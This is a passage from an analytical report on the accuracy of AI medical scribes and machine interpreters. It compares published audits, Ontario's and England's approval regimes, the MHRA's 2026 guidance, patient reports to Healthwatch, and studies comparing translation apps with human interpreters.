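Companies that make documentation software have found similar effects. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at the vendor Augnito used a language model to look for hallucinations in notes from 100 consultations. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model flagged anything that nobody had said explicitly, and 9.1% when it accepted reasonable medical inference. The lower rate was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

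The argument for the looser rule is that doctors routinely make inferences. If a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, a note can reasonably suggest a peptic ulcer even if nobody said "ulcer". But Augnito's looser rule also accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" when the patient's vital signs are normal. These phrases are close to the invented examinations in the telephone notes. The looser rule also produces a lower error figure, which benefits a company that sells scribes.

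Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

### Why published audits disagree

Most earlier audits found that omissions were by far the most common error. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Researchers and medical residents read these aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per note, and 31 notes (70%) had at least one. The two products made 66 and 61 errors, but omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 25% of the second product's errors and 6% of the first's.

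A 2025 study led by Taylor Anderson at Oregon Health & Science University tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits. In an earlier study by Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts and made 23.6 errors per case, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*.

| Study | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
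|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Experts used a list of key facts | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues, first product | Residents who had read the script aloud | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reviewers used a checklist for each case | 76% |
| Biro and colleagues, second product | Residents who had read the script aloud | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models, with a strict instruction to reject | 23% |

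Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method could produce a spread of this size. Their experiment supports this better for the total than for the mix of errors. Across the four review standards, omissions made up 22% to 34% of the upheld errors, still far below 54%.

Part of the remaining gap arose because the panel upheld only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for fabrications. A reviewer can easily check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. If the panel had upheld candidates from both searches at the same rate, omissions would have made up about 44% of the total.

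The panel also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. The researchers re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that ten had been rejected for this reason.

The way reviewers search probably explains much of the rest. A reviewer with a list of key facts will notice each one that is missing, but a list can't include everything a scribe might invent, so human audits are biased towards finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by the same team, reports that AI models do little better than chance at noticing what a note leaves out. The 23% is therefore probably too low, and some of the higher figures may be too high. Products also differ, as Biro and colleagues showed by testing two scribes under one standard.

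The smallest published rates, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, come from a study that counted sentences. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written. Most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes a scribe. O'Kane and colleagues cite both rates in their review.

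The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences and the 31.3% rate is a share of notes, so they cannot be compared directly. At 1.47%, a note of 25 sentences would contain 0.37 hallucinated sentences on average. If these fell at random, about 31% of notes would have at least one. Errors usually cluster, so the real share would be lower, but the two figures could describe notes of fairly similar quality. Definitions also vary. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others also include inconsistencies and omissions.

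### A pilot in working clinics

All these audits used simulated visits or reviewed notes away from the clinic. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at UC Davis Health to judge notes from their own visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used a scribe to create 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them, or 4.7%. They usually reviewed a note within a few hours of the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

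| Error | Notes | Share of the 356 | Notes with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said, but wrongly included or attributed) | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

The physicians rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it). Errors rated 4 or 5 included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

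The preprint and the journal article give different figures for these serious errors. The abstract of the preprint, *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient-listening generative AI*, reports them in 2.5% of notes and no significant errors in over 80%. The corresponding figures in the journal article are 5.3% (19 notes) and 94.7%.

The article's table supports the higher figure for serious errors. It lists 23 errors rated 4 or 5, which could well fall in 19 notes if a few notes had more than one. Nine of the 23 were hallucinations, and nine notes are 2.5% of 356, so the preprint may have reported the largest category as the total.

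Even the 94.7% depends on which errors count as significant. The physicians gave a 3 to a note that wrongly said the patient was taking methadone, and a 2 to one that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Neither counts as a significant error in the article's total. By the physicians' scores, 32% of the notes had at least one problem. That is close to the 31.3% in the audit by Fox and colleagues, but the standards are so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

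The two studies are easier to compare on omissions, because both report the share of notes with at least one. Taylor and colleagues found 18% and Fox and colleagues 15.4%. The physicians in the Taylor study could report only the omissions they remembered, so 18% is probably an underestimate. They were also early adopters who volunteered, and most reviewed fewer than the 20 notes the researchers asked for.

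The scribe's supplier also measured how much physicians changed the drafts, but could provide figures for only 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited and changed 9% of the words in the median note. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians may have read the notes they left unedited, since many drafts had no errors to correct. But physicians who hardly change anything will leave in any errors their drafts contain.

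### Clinicians' notes have errors too

A common reply to these findings is that clinicians' own notes are not perfect either. Fox and colleagues could not test this because they had no clinician-written notes to compare, but several other studies have made the comparison.

The largest difference in favour of clinicians comes from a study that Ashok Reddy led for the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one.

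The raters used a modified version of PDQI-9, a standard scale for note quality, with ten qualities and a maximum of 50 points. The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' for all five visits. The largest gap was for a patient with acute low back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 and scribes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). Averaged over all the visits, the scribes did worst on thoroughness, trailing clinicians by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. The gaps were wider for recordings with background noise or a speaker in a mask, according to Federal Practitioner.

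The clinicians in that study wrote from a recording, with no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than the ones they write on a working day. Comparisons with notes from real clinics have favoured the scribes. In a trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6 for the same 18 appointments. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.67).

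*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared a scribe's unedited notes with doctors' handwritten ones from 49 visits at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. The scribe's notes were better for 48 visits and equal for one. The researchers estimated that clinically significant errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes, which also contained hallucinations. This is strong evidence that a scribe can improve on hurried handwriting, but weak evidence about clinics where doctors type or dictate.

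The scribe company Suki published a comparison that falls between these results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's software and a specialist each wrote a note from the same recording and transcript. Blinded reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They rated the specialists' notes slightly higher overall (4.25 compared with 4.20 out of 5) but preferred the AI note more often (47% compared with 39%).

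Reviewers find unsupported statements in physicians' notes too, but the 20% figure may not apply to ordinary practice. The physicians had never met the patients, and one physician wrote all the notes for each specialty. The recordings were also unusual. Suki excluded any that contained information that could identify the patient or were too poor to transcribe, and only 126 of the 930 visits it screened qualified. The reviewers may also have counted some reasonable inferences as hallucinations, as happened under Augnito's strict rule.

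These studies all compare a clinician's note with a scribe's draft, but a clinic needs to know whether the notes its clinicians sign are more accurate with a scribe or without one. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no study had yet examined the edited note that goes into the patient's chart.

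## Ontario and England: how two health systems admitted AI scribes

Both health systems admitted AI scribes before such a study had been done. In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario began offering clinicians a list of 20 approved scribe vendors, and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published its first national guidance on scribes. Ontario tested notes from every vendor and approved these 20 even though all of them had submitted notes with errors. NHS England ran no test of its own and relied on suppliers' declarations and on checks by the hospitals and general practices that bought the products.

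### How Ontario scored its vendors

The main account of Ontario's process is a 2026 report by the province's independent Auditor General, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Supply Ontario, a procurement agency, ran the competition in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, a body that helps doctors adopt digital tools. Clinicians don't have to buy from the resulting list and may still use a scribe that never went through the process.

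In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored these vendors and approved those with at least 371 of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
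| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

Accuracy counted for 3.8% of the score. A vendor's presence in Ontario, which included factors such as its ownership and the location of its headquarters, counted for eight times as much. The clinical format criterion also covered whether vendors monitored and improved their accuracy, but that part assessed their procedures rather than the quality of their notes.

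No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with full marks on every other criterion could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed with 407 points. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, only 12 of them for accuracy, so it would have passed with no accuracy points.

### Two recordings, 20 vendors

The accuracy score depended on a single exercise. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their software unsupervised and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then compared the notes with the recordings.

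Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Fox and colleagues found the same kind of error in notes of telephone consultations that included examination findings.

Omissions were the most common problem. Seventeen of the 20 scribes (85%) missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one recording, and six of them did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had such a gap. The audit's summary chart shows only those six, which makes the problem appear to affect 30% of the products.

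Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any product makes errors in a clinic, and the audit doesn't grade the errors by severity. But the conditions favoured the vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes before submitting them. If any vendor did so, its ordinary notes were probably worse than the ones the evaluators saw.

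Supply Ontario also relied on vendors' own descriptions of how they controlled bias, for example against patients with different accents, and did not ask for test results. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no external security report or certificate.

### The recommendations and the reply

Five of the audit's ten recommendations concern scribes, and Supply Ontario accepted all but half of one. It refused to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future competitions, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together already gave them enough. But vendors themselves had declared that they met the mandatory requirements.

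Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases. It gave security and privacy controls as the reason and did not mention accuracy, so a vendor whose scribe writes poor notes may still be able to win approval.

The Auditor General of Ontario also recommended that scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. OntarioMD had issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but the software did not require doctors to confirm their review. Supply Ontario said it would work with vendors to find out whether it was feasible to make confirmation mandatory in future purchases. It also agreed to require evidence of bias testing and to "consider" live demonstrations. None of the five recommendations was to retest the accuracy of the 20 products that clinicians can already buy.

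Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, defended the programme. He told reporters that the errors had occurred "in the testing mode" and that "modifications were then done", according to the website The Slop. He added that a professional oversees every decision an AI system produces.

The first argument has some merit. The audit appeared in May 2026, but the tests took place before April 2025, and vendors may have replaced the underlying models since then. However, the audit describes no second test to show whether the modifications worked. The three products that Fox and colleagues tested in August 2026 still got medicines and allergies wrong, although nobody outside the research team knows whether any of them is on Ontario's list.

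The second argument depends on how carefully clinicians read the notes, and they can easily overlook a plausible wrong drug or a missing detail.

### England's guidance and registry

NHS England published the first version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025. Under the guidance, products that only transcribe were "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Suppliers of summarising scribes would therefore have to register them with Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

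In June, NHS England's Alec Price-Forbes wrote to health service technology leaders that every summarising scribe needed at least Class I status. This is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers certify their own products, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. Price-Forbes warned that clinicians were still widely using non-compliant products, some of them on free trials. The local hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for such products, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

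Class I status and mandatory clinician review do not guarantee a correct record. Fortune (2025) reported that a patient was misdiagnosed after a general practice used an AI tool from Anima Health. The tool was in Class I, the lowest risk class, and a clinician was supposed to check its output before it entered the record, but the practice apparently failed to address the factual errors first.

In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 scribe suppliers, which has since grown to 30. Suppliers had to hold Class I status, a current assessment against the health service's digital technology criteria and evidence of benefit in the NHS, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026).

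The registry contains suppliers' documents, not a list of tested products. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the suppliers. The *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells buyers that all assurance "sits with your local NHS organisation".

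The Auditor General of Ontario cited England as a model. According to the audit, England's April 2025 guidance directed the health service to use only scribes "assessed for safety and compliance" through Class I registration. But suppliers make that assessment themselves, so England's requirement was closer to Ontario's first stage than the comparison implies. Eleven weeks after the Auditor General signed the report, the MHRA decided that most ordinary scribes did not need medical device status.

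### The decision of 29 July 2026

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies existing law. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Regulators infer that intention from the product's instructions, labelling and advertising, and from what it is designed to do. Using a language model or being used in a clinic does not by itself make a product a medical device.

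The MHRA gives nine examples. Five are not devices, provided that a clinician reviews the output:

- a scribe that transcribes a consultation
- one that summarises it
- one that sorts the information into structured lists, such as current medicines
- one that suggests clinical codes for conditions someone named aloud
- one that drafts a letter or discharge summary

A scribe becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, if it orders tests without a clinician's approval, or if its advertising makes medical claims. Two of the examples describe scribes with the same function, summarising a conversation, but the second is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't cancel a medical claim made elsewhere.

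Hallucinations do not by themselves change a product's regulatory status. If a scribe that is meant only to summarise invents a diagnosis, the diagnosis is an unintended output and does not give the product a new intended purpose. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through product design before relying on warnings.

It is unclear how the MHRA could enforce this expectation. The law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that the regulator has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a medical device. The firm suggests that if a manufacturer fails to limit its product, the MHRA could treat the failure as an implied medical claim, or the manufacturer could fall short of DCB0129, the clinical safety standard for digital products in the English health service, and lose its NHS customers.

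### Industry's welcome and the physicians' objection

Bristows welcomed the decision, arguing that the earlier guidance had created uncertainty for manufacturers and delayed the adoption of AI in the health service. The firm said NHS England had in effect treated every scribe as a device, a slight overstatement because the April 2025 guidance had exempted products that only transcribe. The MHRA and NHS England said the change gave suppliers and hospitals the clarity to adopt scribes "safely and with confidence", according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*.

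The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objected, arguing that a summarising scribe does more than record. It selects what is important enough to go into the note, which can influence diagnosis and treatment. The college also fears that regulators will treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. It says individual clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility when a note causes harm.

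The first argument fits the evidence, since one of the products Fox and colleagues tested often left out the working diagnosis. The MHRA's two identical scribes confirm the second, although device law works this way for other products too.

The loss of Class I status matters more after a purchase than before it. No independent body had tested those scribes for accuracy anyway, but manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products once they are on sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of exempt scribes have no such duty under device law, so a hospital that discovers a dangerous error may have no reliable way to learn whether others have seen it.

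NHS England has tried to fill this gap by asking more of buyers. Its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA on the day of the decision, tells boards to ensure that users review and approve everything a scribe produces before anyone relies on it for care. It also says contracts should let the hospital monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

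The current guidance also asks each organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case, audit its clinical documentation and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It limits pilots to four months. It asks organisations to define their own measures of accuracy but does not specify an acceptable error rate or how many notes to check, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

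On 6 August, eight days after the decision, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced a formal investigation of scribes in NHS hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). The body investigates risks to patients in England and is independent of the health service.

### What patients reported to Healthwatch

Some of the errors that reached patients in England are known because the patients noticed them. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, has collected their accounts. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described several at the end of August 2026:

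- A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had demyelination.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

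The Prozac instruction was an addition, although The Next Web concludes that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases. Either speech recognition or the drafting model may have dropped the "null".

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to take part. A patient who worked in healthcare found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but staff called the error "a typo". One person said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. A patient with a communication disability said the notes did not reflect what they had meant to say.

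Healthwatch England's earlier review, *AI in NHS care*, mentions a consultation in which the recording stopped halfway. The software "simply made up the second half based on what it had learned", according to a trade journal's report of the case.

These are case reports and give no error rate. Nobody knows how many notes the patients' stories came from. Patients who never read their notes, or did not recognise a mistake in them, could not report it, and people with a bad experience are more likely to write in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes. The cases do show that errors in critical items passed sign-off in real clinics, which tests on simulated consultations cannot show.

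The polling is more representative, but it measures opinions, not errors. YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults for Healthwatch in April 2026 and found 38% in favour of introducing scribes and 37% against. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%. Almost half (48%) would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. If a patient holds back because of the scribe, comparing the record with the recording would not reveal what is missing.

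Most (69%) said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the note. Of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that anyone had used a scribe. In many cases nobody had, but patients who don't know about a scribe have little reason to look for its mistakes. Healthwatch wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book, and to tell them whom to contact about an error.

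### Checks before and after purchase

| | Ontario | England |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own declarations | Security controls, comprehensive notes | Clinical safety, data protection; device status where it applies |
| Central test of the notes | Two simulated recordings, no pass mark | None |
| Local checks before use | None required by the vendor list | Safety case, risk log and data protection assessment |
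| Clinician's review | Guidelines, but no confirmation in the software | Guidance requires review and approval |
| Checks after purchase | Yearly security reports | Local audits and incident reports |

On paper, England asks more of hospitals and practices after they buy a scribe, but the result depends on whether each has the staff to do the work. Ontario's single test had faults, but it put every vendor through the same two consultations. English buyers can read each supplier's evidence in the registry, but they have no common test for comparing 30 suppliers. The lack of an English figure comparable to Ontario's 12 wrong drugs therefore does not show that the English products are more accurate.

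Neither system appears to have changed its rules since September 2026, while scribes have continued to spread. OntarioMD (2026) announced in October that AI was becoming part of clinical practice in the province, based on its first extensive survey of community clinicians on the subject. On 4 December Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care*, urged patients to refuse scribes because of the risks, but patients can do so only if someone tells them a scribe is being used.

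## Machine interpretation and translation between patient and clinician

A clinician can catch an AI scribe's mistake when signing the draft note, but a machine interpreter's mistake reaches the patient within seconds, in a language the clinician usually can't check. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *There's not an APP for That*, write that outpatient clinics, emergency departments and telehealth services have adopted translation apps because interpreters are scarce, often without first evaluating the apps' accuracy.

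### How a machine interpreter works

Machine interpreting systems usually chain together a speech recogniser that transcribes what the speaker said, a translation model that translates the text, and a speech synthesiser that reads the translation aloud. Some newer systems instead use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. Both kinds also have to identify the language being spoken.

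Each program in the chain works only from what the previous one produced. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that talks to patients by telephone, gives the example of a Spanish-speaking patient whose "sí" a recogniser can transcribe as the letter C or the English word "see". The translation model then has no "yes" to translate, and the clinician may get a wrong answer to a safety question. The developers try to prevent this by identifying the language continuously and switching all three programs when it changes. They also report that recognisers covering many languages usually make more errors than those built for one, and that Arabic is especially difficult because its dialects differ widely.

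Text invented by the speech recogniser can also pass into the translation. If the recogniser outputs a sentence during a pause, as Whisper sometimes does, the translation model will translate it and the patient will hear it as the doctor's words.

The synthetic voice sounds equally confident whether the translation is right or wrong. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, calls this a "confidence illusion" and contrasts it with human interpreters, who can say they are unsure or ask the speaker to explain. In an invented but realistic example, a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, and the software translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". Nothing in the English sentence suggests a problem, and the clinician decides that further tests can wait.

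*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that some clinicians check translations by watching the patient's face and gestures, and some use back-translation, in which the software translates its own output back into the original language. Back-translation catches some errors but misses those that are reversed when the text is translated back. Software that turned "intoxicado" into "intoxicated" could well turn "intoxicated" back into "intoxicado", and the check would then miss the mistranslation that misled Willie Ramirez's doctor.

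### Google Translate and interpreters in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' speech, each 33 to 140 words long, from recordings of real outpatient visits. An investigator spoke each passage into Google Translate, and qualified medical interpreters interpreted the same passages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated every version back into English. Two bilingual researchers compared the results with the doctors' words, and a clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether the errors mattered clinically.

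The abstract mentions seven languages, but the methods and results cover six. The table shows how many of the 14 passages in each language contained a clinically significant error.

| Language | Google Translate | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All 84 renderings | 28 (33.3%) | 4 (4.8%) |

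The app omitted things, mistranslated the names of medicines and sometimes gave the opposite of what the doctor had said. It did much worse in the four less common languages (42.9% of passages) than in Spanish and Vietnamese (14.3%).

The paper's counts are more reliable than its statistics. It reports that the odds of a clinical error were 14 times as high with the app, but that figure equals the 56 passages the app rendered correctly divided by the four the interpreters got wrong. The paper's three other odds ratios comparing the app with the interpreters follow the same pattern. Calculated from the table, the odds were about ten times as high, a difference still far too large to be chance.

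The gap in errors of any kind is less certain. The researchers marked 28 of the app's renderings and 17 of the interpreters' as linguistically wrong, and this difference could be due to chance, depending on how often both failed on the same passage. The paper also does not explain why it lists eight clinical errors but only four linguistic ones for the app in Burmese, when the clinician was supposed to review only passages with a linguistic error.

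Back-translation adds some noise. The interpreters' Amharic renderings had more linguistic errors than the app's (nine compared with six) and contained three of the four clinical errors attributed to interpreters. The Amharic interpreting may have been poor, or the person who translated it back into English may have made the mistakes.

The study tested only the doctor's side of the conversation, which may be easier to translate. Lopez Vera cites a systematic review that found translation tools performed reasonably well from English but much worse into English, particularly from non-European languages. A patient's account of their symptoms might therefore be translated less accurately than the doctor's advice. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, the title of what appears to be the journal version, names the product and fairly describes the study as exploratory.

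### LingualAI and the margin of 0.30

*Evaluating LingualAI*, published in May 2026, reported a much more favourable result for an app that its own research team had built. Two pairs of native speakers acted out three ear, nose and throat consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, 33 lines in all. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters each translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians then listened to anonymised recordings and scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

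The researchers tested whether the app was "non-inferior", meaning at most 0.30 points worse than the interpreters, a margin they had set in advance. To pass, the whole plausible range for the interpreters' lead, not just the average, had to be below 0.30.

| Quality | Interpreters' average lead | App within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 0.07 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | Yes |
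| Completeness | 0.14 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 (up to 0.32) | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 (up to 0.34) | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | No |
| Intonation and rhythm | 0.59 | No |
| Clinician's confidence in using it | 0.61 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | No |

The app conveyed the content nearly as well as the interpreters did but sounded much worse. The preprint of *Evaluating LingualAI* named two primary measures, terminology and meaning, and the app passed both. The journal article lists clarity as a third primary measure, which the app failed. Clarity belongs among the primary measures because a correct sentence is of little use to a patient who can't make it out.

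Rare, dangerous errors can have little effect on an average score. If the app had got one of the 33 lines completely wrong, even a line containing the dose, and every clinician had given it 1 instead of 5, the app's average would have fallen by only 0.12 points, less than half the margin. The result for meaning therefore doesn't rule out the kind of error that Feinberg and colleagues counted.

The nine clinicians also disagreed considerably, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The preprint attributes this to their scoring on first impressions. It also reports that the app averaged about 9.7 seconds per translation, which adds up to more than five minutes of waiting over 33 lines. The app cost much less per session than telephone or video interpreters. The researchers recommend it as an aid when no interpreter is available, though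 ideally with an interpreter still involved.

### Three tools on real consultations

The choice of tool can matter as much as the choice between machine and human. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) used recordings of 20 cardiology and lung clinic visits at a hospital in Taiwan. The researchers transcribed all 2,450 utterances word for word, including unfinished sentences, and translated them into Japanese with each tool. UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, relies mainly on Google's technology for translation, which helps explain why its output was identical to Google Translate's for 87% of utterances.

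Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 of the utterances from 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk each had a median of 2. Those two tools tended to translate literally, lose part of the clinical meaning or phrase things misleadingly.

Some of ChatGPT's lead came from how the test was set up. The researchers told ChatGPT that the text was from a heart or lung clinic and labelled each speaker as doctor, patient, relative or staff, but gave the other tools no such prompt. An investigator also picked the 40 utterances, after removing those that all three tools had translated identically. Removing them can't have made much difference, since ChatGPT's output matched Google Translate's for only 4.9% of utterances, but the paper doesn't explain how the investigator chose 40 from the thousands that remained.

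Fourteen Japanese residents of Taiwan also scored 25 utterances for satisfaction. The paper's text gives median scores of 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for UD Talk, but its results table reverses them. Ten of the 14 residents recommended ChatGPT afterwards, so the table's columns are probably in the wrong order.

No human interpreter translated the same utterances, so the study can't show how close ChatGPT came to one. Two of the three tools also worked from accurate written transcripts, which did not require speech recognition. For the third, UD Talk, a research assistant read the text aloud, presumably far more clearly than a breathless patient would speak. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer models may do better.

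### No Barrier's claim

No Barrier, an American company that sells an AI medical interpreter, says its product outperforms human interpreters. It reports 64 errors for its tool, compared with 135 and 187 for two global interpreting agencies, and accuracy scores of 6.38 out of 7, compared with 5.59 and 4.93. It also says that human interpreters did noticeably worse when working into a language that was not their native one, while its tool scored about the same in both directions.

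No published paper seems to describe the study behind these figures, so outsiders can't tell which languages and scripts the company used, who scored the results, or whether the scorers knew which rendering was the company's. The company's headline figure, a 25.3% higher accuracy rate, also doesn't match its own scores, which are 14% above one agency's and 29% above the other's.

The claim could be true. In the Californian recordings described earlier, trained professionals made errors in about a quarter of segments, and an agency interpreter working by telephone may do worse than the in-person interpreters whom Feinberg and colleagues tested. But a hospital would need to see the study before relying on the claim.

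A separate study of No Barrier at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, examined the preferences of 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients. According to Digital Journal, patients liked the AI interpreter because it was instant and private but preferred a human on video for emotional or high-stakes conversations. These findings are useful evidence of what patients want but not of accuracy, since patients in the Californian study were poor judges of it.

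### Why the results conflict

| Test | Languages | Material | What the raters did | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate against interpreters | English into six languages | 14 passages of doctors' real speech | Marked each passage right or wrong | University researchers |
| LingualAI against interpreters | English and Spanish, both ways | 33 scripted lines | Scored 12 qualities from 1 to 5 | The app's own developers |
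| ChatGPT against two other tools | Chinese into Japanese | 40 utterances from real visits | Scored accuracy from 0 to 5 | Hospital and university researchers |

Much of the apparent conflict between the first two tests disappears when they are compared on the same language. In 14 Spanish passages, Feinberg and colleagues found two clinical errors for Google Translate and none for the interpreters, a difference that could easily be chance. LingualAI was tested only on Spanish and English, whereas 24 of the 28 clinical errors in the first study were in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. A clinic whose patients mostly speak Spanish could therefore reasonably reach a different decision from one that serves refugees from Myanmar.

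The material also differed. Actors speak scripted lines one at a time and finish their sentences. One of the real passages, about pain behind a patient's knee, runs together a possible cyst, a clot already ruled out, infection, swelling and blood tests, with several "ah"s. The software has more chances to fail on a long passage, and one serious mistake was enough to mark the whole passage as wrong. Averaging scores over 33 lines instead reduces the effect of a single mistake.

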